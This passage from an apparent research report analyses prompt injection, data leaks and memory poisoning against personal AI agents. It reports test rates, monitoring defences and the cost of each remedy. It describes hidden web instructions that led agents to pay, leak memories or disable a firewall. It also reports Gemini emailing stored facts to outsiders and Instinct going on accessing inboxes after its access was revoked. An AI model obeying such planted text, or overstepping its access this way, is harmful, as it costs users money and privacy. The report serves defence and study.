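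Real fleets probably fall somewhere between the two. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney) describes a laboratory test in which one hidden instruction took over every run of an email summariser. The program had no protection against injection, and every run used the same setup. Personalised agents have different histories and tasks, so their responses should vary more. But anyone can open an account with a consumer agent and test a text before planting it, so the texts attackers choose may work better than average.

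With Muse, a planted instruction most often fails at the third step, because the agent asks the user before it buys anything. A request for $3 would succeed mainly with users who approve without reading.

### Requests for money on real websites

Someone has already tried to collect such small sums. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a website that posed as documentation for programming software. The site contained instructions, hidden from human visitors, for AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, payable by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. The site's operator had also pushed it up the search results, which increases how many agents read it. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the scheme was partly an ordinary scam aimed at programmers.

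Zscaler linked the operator to ten code repositories that led to similar sites. According to SC Media, these sites asked agents for small payments under pretexts such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the operator may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

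Zscaler tested whether agents would pay by building one with a web browser and a payment tool and running it in a sandbox, a closed test environment with no real money. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested (two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). It had full authority to pay and no spending limit, so the test mostly measured whether models obey. The test left out the approvals and payment checks that a consumer service would add.

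The result also doesn't mean that 15% of agents (4 in 26) would pay in a fleet that runs on a single model. Neither Muse nor Dots runs on any of the four models that paid.

Zscaler did not show that anybody had lost money. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received payments, but they were larger than the sum the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. The wallet's records would not show card payments. But *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the case caused financial losses. Zscaler's phrase "measurable real-world impact" refers to its sandbox results.

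Forcepoint, another security company, had found cruder requests in April. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani lists ten planted instructions from live websites. Two sought money, one by telling agents to send $5,000 through PayPal and the other by directing them to a donation page. Some of the other eight had harmful aims, such as deleting files or obtaining a secret key, while others were close to jokes, such as an instruction to write a poem about corn. Sewani considers the PayPal instruction ready for immediate use, but he identifies no victim and no agent that obeyed it.

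Google published the largest search, also in April. It scanned several versions of Common Crawl, an archive of public websites that adds 2–3 billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, then used the Gemini model to check whether the text was out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI answers and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data or destroy files, mostly unsophisticated. Google's categories don't include requests for payment.

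Google reports that malicious instructions became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, their number would triple in a year, but Google doesn't give a count, so the increase could be from a very small base.

Google attributes most of what it found to individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks, but Sewani thinks similar wording on several sites points to organised tools. Ten examples are too few to establish that, and pranksters also copy each other.

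Both searches may have missed the kind of text most likely to work. They looked for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which a prankster is likely to use but a request written like an ordinary bill doesn't need. Google's archive also leaves out most social media, and neither search covered private email, where a planted bill might look most natural. It is fair to conclude that crude injections are common on the public web and that successful thefts are not yet documented, but the searches provide little evidence of how many carefully written payment requests exist.

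### How often agents obey

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, May 2026) measured obedience to planted instructions under more realistic conditions. It tested OpenClaw, the personal agent on which the CONTRA simulations were modelled, on a real server with test accounts for email and chat and a working cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Each of the 169 test cases combined a place to plant the instruction, a style of deception and one of five goals. One goal was to transfer cryptocurrency, and the others included forwarding a summary of private email and turning off the server's firewall.

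The overall attack success rate was 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% with Kimi K2.5, 27.2% with GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% with GLM-5 and 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates cover all five goals, so the rate for money transfers alone may differ. The success rate depended more on where the researchers planted the text than on which model they used.

| Where the text was | Cases per model | Success rate across the five models |
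|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% for all five |
| Linked code repository | 4 | 50–100% |
| File on the agent's server | 50 | 0–50% |
| Email | 50 | 2–20% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0–20% |

Planted instructions work best in places that are poorly suited to robbing many users. A message in a group chat reaches only the agents in that group. A public web post could reach a whole fleet of agents, but it never worked on four of the models and worked in 20% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Email is more worrying because a scammer can send the same message to millions of people.

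The low rates for email are less reassuring than they look. The 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 is one success in 50 cases. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the cases, so the successful email may have worked by luck, or it may work nearly every time. If it does work nearly every time, an attacker who found it could use only that email and discard the other 49.

Planted instructions succeeded every time in group chats because of a fault in OpenClaw's own software. It passed messages from other group members to the model with the same label as messages from the user, so even a well-trained model had little chance of telling them apart. In the remaining 154 cases, success rates ranged from about 2% to 23%. The fault affected every model, and better labelling could help all of them.

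There is less evidence about many users at once. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test in which an attacker who controlled one shared service compromised an average of 8.5 to 9.9 of ten users' coding agents, depending on the model. However, the test used ten different attacks and didn't repeat any of them across the users.

### Separating instructions from data

Providers can try to stop the attack at the second step by helping the model distinguish its user's wishes from other text it reads. Software can label text with its source, and training can teach the model to give the user's request priority over anything on a web page. An agent looking for insurance should then treat "buy this policy" on a comparison site as information about the site.

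This protection depends on correct labels as well as good training. OpenClaw's labels were wrong for group chats, and Muse had a related flaw that let a web page imitate messages from Muse's browsing tool. Training can improve resistance but not make it complete. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

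Trustworthy information from elsewhere can make a deceptive page easier to recognise. Zscaler also tested a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that instructed AI models to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they were also given the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given it with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given the fake alone.

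A personalised agent often has this kind of information already. If last year's policy gives the insurer's web address, the agent can compare it with the address of the payment page. The agent has no such record for a company its user has never dealt with, but the provider could keep a list of verified company web addresses for all its users.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents treat a link as riskier if they can't confirm that it already existed on the public web, and they ask the user before following it. This helps against links that an attacker creates for one victim, but it may do little against a scam site that anyone can find through a search engine. OpenAI also requires approval for risky actions and acknowledges that its safeguards don't remove the danger entirely.

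### Rules that the model can't change

Another approach is to accept that the model will make mistakes and have separate software check what it tries to do. If a user asks for a programming error to be fixed and the model tries to pay $3 to an unknown recipient, the software can check whether the payment fits the request, and refuse it or show it to the user. It can do this without judging whether a web page is trustworthy.

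Zhao and colleagues added such a policy gate to OpenClaw. A filter first checks the text the model will read for suspicious instructions. Before the agent uses a tool, the gate applies fixed rules to the tool, the details of the action and any earlier warnings, then allows the action, blocks it or holds it for human review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%.

The gate rarely interrupted ordinary work. Across 123 harmless tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls, of which the gate sent 8 for review and blocked 1, or about one interruption for every 14 tasks. Muruaga counted failed tasks instead of interruptions, so the two experiments' effects on ordinary work can't be compared directly. Zhao and colleagues note that the custom rules didn't apply to many of the tools in their harmless tasks. An agent that shops every day would presumably trigger more reviews.

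The fall to zero needs similar caution. The researchers wrote seven of the rules specifically for the dangers in their test environment, and they tested the gate with only one model. They also counted an attack as stopped if the gate held it for review, so the result holds only if the reviewer rejects every such attack. Even if the 169 cases had been a random sample of real attacks, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.8%, or 1,800 of every 100,000 agents that read a planted text.

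*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea on more cases and across different kinds of agent. It places a checkpoint between agents and the tools they use. Every action must pass the checkpoint before taking effect, whether the agent is clicking on a screen or contacting a payment service directly. The checkpoint first applies explicit rules and searches for private data that the agent shouldn't pass on. If these checks don't settle whether to allow the action, language models assess what it means given the user's request and what the agent has done so far.

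The researchers tested the system on 1,220 recorded situations in which an agent was about to act. It caught 340 of 352 unsafe actions (96.6%) and wrongly stopped 17 of 868 safe ones (2%). When the same language model judged every action by itself, it caught 98.6% of the unsafe actions but wrongly stopped 11.4% of the safe ones. At these rates, a user whose agent takes 40 safe actions a month would face roughly one unnecessary interruption with the system and five with the language model by itself.

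The system did worse in a live test on simulated Android phones, where it blocked 82.5% of attacks. It also can't examine actions that bypass its checkpoint. For example, a rule about payments won't apply if an agent can type card details into a website through a browser the checkpoint doesn't monitor.

In the $3 example, 1,000 agents reached the final step. A gate that missed 3.4% of unsafe actions would let 34 payments through on average. But the agents share the same gate, and the 1,000 payments would look nearly identical, so the gate would probably stop almost all of them or almost none.

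Sharing the checkpoint does make repairs faster. Chen and colleagues added a rule without changing the agents, their models or their instructions, and the updated system handled 27 of 30 test cases correctly. Once a provider learned of the fake licence page, it could block payments to the page's operator for all users, including those whose agents hadn't found the page yet.

### Counting payments across the fleet

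The checkpoint in *OpenAgentFlow* tracks one session at a time, so it has no record of what other users' agents are buying. A single user's agent has the same limitation. It can obey a spending cap, ask for approval and compare a purchase with the user's request, but it can't detect that 500 other users have just paid the same recipient, or learn of another user's complaint unless the provider passes on the warning. Someone who can see activity across many accounts has to look for these repeated payments and share the warnings.

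Suppose the provider counts how many agents pay a recipient for the first time each day. At the 20th payment, it pauses further payments to that recipient until a person has investigated. In the example, the attacker would get $60 instead of $1,500, plus any payments already under way. With a threshold of k payments and a cap of c dollars on each, the loss to one recipient before the pause is at most

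k × c

For 20 payments and a $50 cap, that is $1,000. Halving either the threshold or the cap halves the possible loss.

The threshold has to be high enough to avoid flagging honest sellers. If 100,000 small shops each gained an average of two first-time customers a day from the fleet, and purchases were independent, a threshold of 10 would wrongly flag about five shops a day and a threshold of 20 would flag almost none. But real purchases aren't independent, since thousands of agents may legitimately buy tickets from the same new website when a concert goes on sale.

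Comparing the purchases with users' requests should help show which ones they wanted. Most people whose agents bought concert tickets will have asked for them, while people whose agents bought the fake licence asked for help with a programming error. When the requests don't settle it, the provider could ask some of the buyers whether they wanted the purchase. It could also hold first payments to unfamiliar recipients for an hour and count them before any money leaves. The delay matters most for cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover, but it would annoy users trying to buy something that sells out quickly.

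An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it. Nineteen $3 payments a day to one account would bring in about $21,000 a year, so the provider also needs to count payments over weeks and months. The attacker could instead spread the payments over 100 accounts, which a count by recipient might miss. But all the victims' agents would still have read the same planted text, so a provider that records which page led to each payment could also group payments by page.

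No single organisation sees everything it would need. The table gives the likely position of each.

| Who is checking | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| One user's agent | The user's request, the page and the payment | Payments by other users' agents |
| The agent's provider | Requests, pages and payments across its fleet | Payments from other providers' fleets |
| The wallet or payment service | Recipients and amounts across several fleets | The page that led to a payment |
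| The user's bank | Recipients and amounts across its customers | Whether a person or an agent decided to pay |

Banks already look for suspicious patterns in payments, but even when they detect an agent, they struggle to identify it, a senior bank official told Axios, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). A bank might therefore notice 500 payments to a new recipient without realising that they all came from one provider's agents. NatWest and Bank of America are among the banks that want clearer disclosure when AI takes part in a transaction, ConsumerAffairs reports. If each payment were labelled with the agent's provider, the bank could warn the right company, which could then find the page containing the planted instruction.

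Providers have to weigh this monitoring against the privacy of isolated users. Counting payments requires little more than the recipient, the amount and the time, which the payment service receives anyway. Grouping payments by page, or comparing them with users' requests, requires more sensitive information. A service that encrypts each user's machine could have the machine make the comparison and report only whether the purchase matched the request. That report would be less reliable if the attacker had taken over the machine, but planted text that only persuades an agent to spend $3 doesn't give the attacker that control.

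## What is exposed when stored histories leak

Nobody can take back a stored intent history once a stranger has copied it, whereas a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment. The harm depends largely on what the agent had saved before the leak, which users often can't find out.

### What agents keep and what users can see

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) examined what five services remember about their users: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal facts such as an income, an illness or a passport number. In June and July 2026, automated accounts chatted with each service as these people and mentioned the facts during ordinary tasks. In the first test, the accounts never asked a service to remember anything. Most of the facts were unusual, so a service that later gave the right answer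 had probably stored the fact.

The researchers then deleted the conversations but left the services' saved memories in place. They checked the page where users can view those memories, asked each service what it remembered in general, and asked about each fact specifically. The table counts a fact as stored if any of these checks found it. Most of the counts are converted from percentages, and Replika's total is calculated from the average.

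| Service | Facts stored, out of 83 | Facts users could view |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 |
| Replika | 49 | 32 |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 |
| Claude | 26 | 21 |

On average, the services stored about 41 facts and let users view 17. Someone who deletes every sensitive item they can see may therefore leave more behind than they remove. A short record can still be sensitive. Claude, for example, stored the fewest facts overall but kept all the financial ones.

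Text that users paste in can add to their stored histories. In a second test, the invented users pasted in emails or documents containing phrases such as "remember this" and asked for help with the text. Copilot stored 65.1% of the facts, up from 39.8% in the first test, and Claude stored 47.0%, up from 31.3%. Claude stored no identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, in the first test, but it stored half of them in the second. Replika stored less in the second test than in the first.

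To test deletion, the researchers cleared both the conversations and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. After ordinary chats, ChatGPT revealed the requested fact in 35.0% of its answers before the deletion and 26.7% after it. Copilot's rate fell only from 24.8% to 23.8%, while Gemini's fell from 10.3% to zero and Claude's from 10.1% to 0.6%. After chats with pasted text, Copilot's rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9%, so its deletion may work only some of the time. The facts that ChatGPT still revealed after the deletion included a bowel disease, drug use and experiences of harassment.

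The experiment covered only two invented people on free accounts, and a provider may need more than 48 hours to clear its systems. A service could also guess some facts, such as relationship status, but is less likely to guess a rare illness.

The last test is the most relevant to agents with authority to act for users. Gemini was the only one of the five that sent emails by itself during the study. Jarin and colleagues gave it prompts meant to draw out stored facts, and in 31.9% of tests it sent an outside recipient a fact that nobody had mentioned in that conversation. It leaked 59 of the 83 facts at least once, including a home address and a mother's maiden name. It leaked identifiers much less often, at a rate of about 10%.

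### Why plans reveal more than purchases

A stored intent history reveals more than a list of purchases because it also records what the user considered, why, and what they plan to do next. A purchase list might show a train ticket to another city, while the history could also show that the trip is for a job interview, that the user's current employer doesn't know, and that the user would accept a lower salary. If someone renewing their insurance has told the agent they would pay up to $900 and the best quote is $700, a seller who had read the history could charge $200 more and still make the sale.

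Records that seem harmless separately can also be revealing together. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a calendar entry, an earlier conversation and a later recommendation that together show someone is having medical treatment. The history can include things the user never disclosed, such as wealth the agent inferred from emails. Some of these inferences will be wrong, and a false note about an illness could harm a person as much as a true one if an employer believed it.

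Some leaked information loses its value quickly. A plan to be away next week is useful to a burglar only until the user gets home, but a diagnosis or the answer to a security question stays sensitive for years. In the formula for failure scope, h can shrink after a theft of money as refunds arrive, but after a leak it can keep growing as copies spread, even when the provider has stopped the fault and no new users are affected.

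### One user at a time

Leaks happen on three scales. At the smallest, an agent gives away its own user's details. In July 2026 the security researcher Ayush Paul demonstrated this on his own Claude account. A web page posing as a security check tricked Claude into passing on his name, employer and home town while seeming to answer normally.

Claude's memory has two parts, according to *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026). One is a summary of the user that is updated daily and added to every conversation, and the other is a tool that lets Claude search the user's past conversations. Paul considers the memory system itself secure. The weakness came from combining it with web browsing, because a tool meant only for reading pages could also send information out. Anthropic had already blocked the most obvious way to do this, but Paul found a way around the restriction. Anthropic has since fixed the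 flaw, according to *« Les gens leur confient tout »* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

The demonstration needed no connected accounts, experimental settings or permission to run programs, so many Claude users could have been vulnerable to the same page. Paul tested it only on himself and doesn't give a success rate. It also exposed only three details, far less than a whole history, though one of them, a home town, is a common answer to security questions.

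A planted instruction that asks for personal details has fewer obstacles than one that asks for money. In the earlier $3 payment example, 5,000 agents obeyed the planted text but only 500 payments went through. If the text had asked for personal details instead, it could have exposed all 5,000 users, unless the provider also checked what their agents sent out.

### Between accounts

On the second scale, information crosses from one user's account to another's. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point, a security company, found such a route in ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs programs for users in containers, and containers belonging to different accounts can't contact each other directly. But they could all reach the same internal service for installing software, where one container could leave text that another could read.

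The attacker could use the channel only if the victim opened a shared conversation or used a prompt that the attacker had supplied, and ChatGPT then followed the planted instructions. The data the attacker could get depended on which apps the victim had connected. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched data from a connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session during one ordinary reply. The article mentions no real victims. OpenAI closed the channel after Check Point reported it, but Check Point warns that other companies' assistants may have similar ones.

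As with the faulty login check at Meta, the barriers between users worked, but data got past them through a shared service they didn't cover. Closing that service protected every ChatGPT user at once, but someone could still persuade an agent to misuse a connected mailbox in another way.

A report about Instinct is harder to interpret. One user said the assistant had shown them another person's details, and the company called the details a hallucination, meaning the model had made them up. That is possible, given a case that Investor.bg relayed from the Wall Street Journal. A Gemini-based assistant told a man in Minneapolis about emails from two women he didn't know, who wanted him to buy rum and chocolate bars. It had supposedly found the emails in an account that wasn't his. Google investigated and concluded that the account was inactive and the senders didn't exist.

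When an agent mentions a stranger's details, the user can't tell whether that person is real or invented. The random bank balances in Muse's message raised the same question. The provider can search its records for a person who matches the details. A match on something common, such as a first name, would prove little, but a match on an account number would be strong evidence of a leak. The provider could also check which records the agent had opened before it answered. Without such a check, the agent may have hallucinated the details, but a leak can't be ruled out.

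### The whole store

The largest leaks expose many people's histories at once, without anyone having to deceive an agent. Eilik and Eiliko are small companion robots from the Chinese company Energize Lab. In October 2026 an independent researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, reported finding about 8.3 million conversations with them in a database in Beijing, according to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*. That is almost 50 for every robot the company has made. The database held the conversations as readable text, and some of the company's systems had no login check, so strangers could view messages.

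The company's software also analysed the conversations every night to build household profiles. These had 24 categories of information, including names, ages, addresses and family relationships. Almost 32,000 of the profiles related to children. Such profiles make a leak more harmful, because a thief doesn't have to read millions of conversations to find out who lives where. Energize Lab has not publicly responded to the findings.

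302.ai, a Hong Kong service that lets customers use many companies' models through one account, left more than 144,000 chat logs in online storage with no password or encryption. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that researchers found the storage in early August 2026 and that it was closed about a month later. It isn't known whether anyone else copied the files. The logs contained names, birth dates and postal addresses. Some logs came from a customer support chatbot that another company ran through 302.ai, so the leak may have exposed people who had never heard of the service.

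A break-in at a provider doesn't necessarily expose its users' histories. Anthropic confirmed an intrusion in October that reached some of its sales, human resources and IT systems through another company's business software, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). Anthropic said the intruder hadn't reached the messages that people send to Claude. If Anthropic's account is accurate, keeping those messages separate from its office systems limited the damage.

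The services in these cases differed greatly in what they could do for their users.

| Service | What leaked or was open to strangers | Could it act in a user's name? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | The researcher's name, employer and home town | It could search and read the web |
| ChatGPT | Email data in a demonstration | Yes, through the apps a user had connected |
| Instinct | One person's details, if they were real | Yes, including email, bookings and shopping, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026) |
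| Eilik | 8.3 million conversations, plus household profiles | No purchases or account access reported |
| 302.ai | More than 144,000 chat logs | No purchases or account access reported |

The services with the largest exposures had the least authority to act for users. Their faults were basic, such as missing passwords, and a large provider is more likely to avoid or catch them. These leaks are therefore weak evidence about the chance of a similar one at Muse or Dots, but they do show how much can leak at once when a provider keeps everyone's records in one readable store. A leak from an agent's store could do more harm than either of these if the store also held logins to users' accounts.

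### When someone changes what an agent remembers

A stored history can also cause harm without leaving its owner's account if someone plants a false memory in it, which is called memory poisoning. Some of Eilik's systems let strangers alter a robot's memory, and Azdoufal made one robot insist that the Earth is flat. A companion robot can only repeat such a claim, but a false memory could change where an agent with a payment card sends money.

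*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a supplier's document containing payment details valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the date. On 13 July it uses them to pay an invoice, sending the money to an obsolete account. A filter that looks for suspicious text in the payment request would find nothing, because the request is normal.

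The benchmark contains 310 cases of planted memories in office work, daily life, programming and science. In each case, an agent comes across the malicious content during an ordinary task. In a later session, it gets a normal request that could lead it to use what it saved. In a separate test, the researchers ask the agent to clean up a copy of the poisoned memory. They ran all 310 cases on 24 setups, which combined two agent programs (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models. The table gives the average share of cases that reached each stage.

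| Stage | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent writes to its memory | 91.1% |
| The malicious content persists there | 84.2% |
| The agent recalls it during the later task | 76.1% |
| The agent lets it guide what it does | 53.7% |
| The harmful result follows | 50.3% |

The biggest drop comes when the agent decides whether to follow a memory it has recalled. Software could check at that point whether the agent is allowed to base the action on that memory. In the supplier case, it could require the agent to confirm new payment details with the user, however confidently the memory is worded.

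The 50.3% rate comes from tests that assume the malicious content has already reached the agent and that use a later task designed to bring it up, so it doesn't mean that half of all agents would obey a planted memory. The researchers ran each case only once on each setup, and the model that judged the results agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Rates ranged from 33.9% to 64.5% across setups.

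Repair often damaged the rest of the memory. Among the cases where the malicious content persisted, the agents removed or neutralised it in 86.3%, but they kept every required good memory in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. An agent that forgets a real allergy along with a false bank account has only partly recovered. The software around the model can matter a great deal. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, OpenClaw did both in 93.3% of cases and Hermes in only 24.0%. Agents in a fleet share that software, so a poor repair tool could damage many users' memories during one clean-up.

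### What each remedy limits and what it costs

Providers can limit leaks in several ways. No single measure covers everything, and most of them make the agent less useful.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Store less | All three scales of leak | Details the agent could have used later |
| Delete sooner | All three, for older records | Help with tasks that come up once a year |
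| Use a separate key for each user | The whole store | The history, if only the user has the key and loses it |
| Keep the history on the user's device | The whole store | Work the agent could do while the device is off |
| Divide memory by purpose | One user, and between accounts | Connections between different parts of life |
| Record where each memory came from | Altered memories | Some privacy, if the record itself leaks |

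Storing less is the most dependable protection against leaks, because data the agent never saved can't be stolen from it. A sensible rule would be to save only what the task requires. Salha-Galvan and Xu suggest that a travel assistant may need a user's destination and preferences, but not unrelated medical information or a long conversation history. Jarin and colleagues propose that users opt in to memory, and that the more sensitive categories require consent or a password. However, people can't always predict what will matter. Someone who refuses to let the agent save anything about health may have to mention the same allergy before every restaurant booking.

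Saving less can also make poisoning harder. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that restricting what an agent may save and screening what it may recall together greatly reduced the success of one attack, while the agent stayed useful.

Deleting conversations sooner leaves less for a thief to steal. Someone who has five conversations a day builds up about 5,500 of them in three years, while a 30-day limit would leave only 150. But the limit would also delete last year's insurance policy long before the renewal. The provider could keep documents with a known future use and delete the conversations around them.

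Deletion has to cover the inferred profile and any hidden memories too, and the results from ChatGPT and Copilot suggest that it doesn't always. The agent must also lose access to the original source, because an agent that can still read a user's inbox can rebuild much of what the user deleted. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Instinct kept accessing testers' inboxes after they had revoked its access.

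**Separate keys** protect against someone who copies the stored data. If a provider encrypts 10 million histories with 10 million different keys, a stolen database is unreadable without them, and each stolen key opens only one history. This would have helped with an open store like 302.ai's. The protection is much weaker if the provider keeps all the keys in one place, because a thief who gets in there can open every history.

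Separate keys would not have stopped Paul's demonstration or Check Point's, because an attacker doesn't need the key if they can persuade a running agent or, as NebuSec did, control its machine. If only users held the keys, a provider also couldn't search other people's histories to check a report like the one about Instinct.

**Storing histories on the device** removes the central store, but each history is then only as safe as the phone or laptop that holds it. If the model runs in the provider's data centre, the device still has to send it the data each request needs, and the provider must avoid keeping copies. An agent on a phone may also be unable to watch for a cheaper flight overnight if the phone is off. Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping only the most sensitive memories on the device and having the agent send out a disguised version when a task needs them. A restaurant booking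 could then include "no nuts" without the medical letter about the allergy.

**Dividing memory by purpose** limits what one deceived agent can reveal. Suppose a history has five equal parts (health, money, work, travel and family), and the agent opens only the parts each task needs. A malicious page that the agent reads while booking a flight could expose a fifth of the history, or two-fifths if the booking also needs the money part. Dividing the memory would have limited the harm in a case like Paul's, where every conversation includes a summary of the user. It does not protect against someone who steals all five parts together.

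The division also hides connections that make a personal agent useful. An agent planning a trip using only the travel section might book a flight on the day of a hospital appointment. A shared calendar that marks the day as "busy" would prevent this without revealing the reason. Such arrangements take work to design, and users will sometimes want the agent to look at everything.

**Records of where memories came from** help mainly with repair. In *Persistent Agent Memory Poisoning and Incomplete Repair*, Promptfoo, which sells AI security tools, recommends recording each memory's source and authority, along with the task and the time the agent saved it. The agent could then treat payment details from a supplier's document as a claim to check, and the user's own instruction as permission.

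*memorywire* (2026) compares ways of recovering after someone has planted 30 false entries in an agent's memory. Its score is

[2eu / (e + u)] × s

where e measures how completely the repair removes the false entries, u measures how much useful memory survives and s measures how well the memory resists their return. Doing nothing makes e zero and wiping everything makes u zero, so both score zero. With illustrative values of e = 0.9, u = 0.8 and s = 1, a repair would score about 0.85. Scanning the memories for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because a plausible false fact doesn't look like an attack. Records of each entry's origin were the most effective tool tested. However, the same researchers designed the record format and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

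Knowing where one memory came from may not be enough, because an agent can draw further conclusions from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which one mistake appeared in three memories: the raw evidence, an observation based on it and a short answer. A full reset removed all three but also lost useful context, and the agent then gave a different wrong answer. A targeted repair traced the links between the memories, deleted only the three false ones and recovered the right answer. This single case was chosen to illustrate the method, so it gives no success rate.

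These records can make a leak worse, because they may show which doctor, friend or email a fact came from. A provider could reduce this risk by storing a reference number with each memory and encrypting the list of sources with a separate key. The agent would need only a label showing whether a memory came from its user, so the full list could stay locked until it was needed for a repair.
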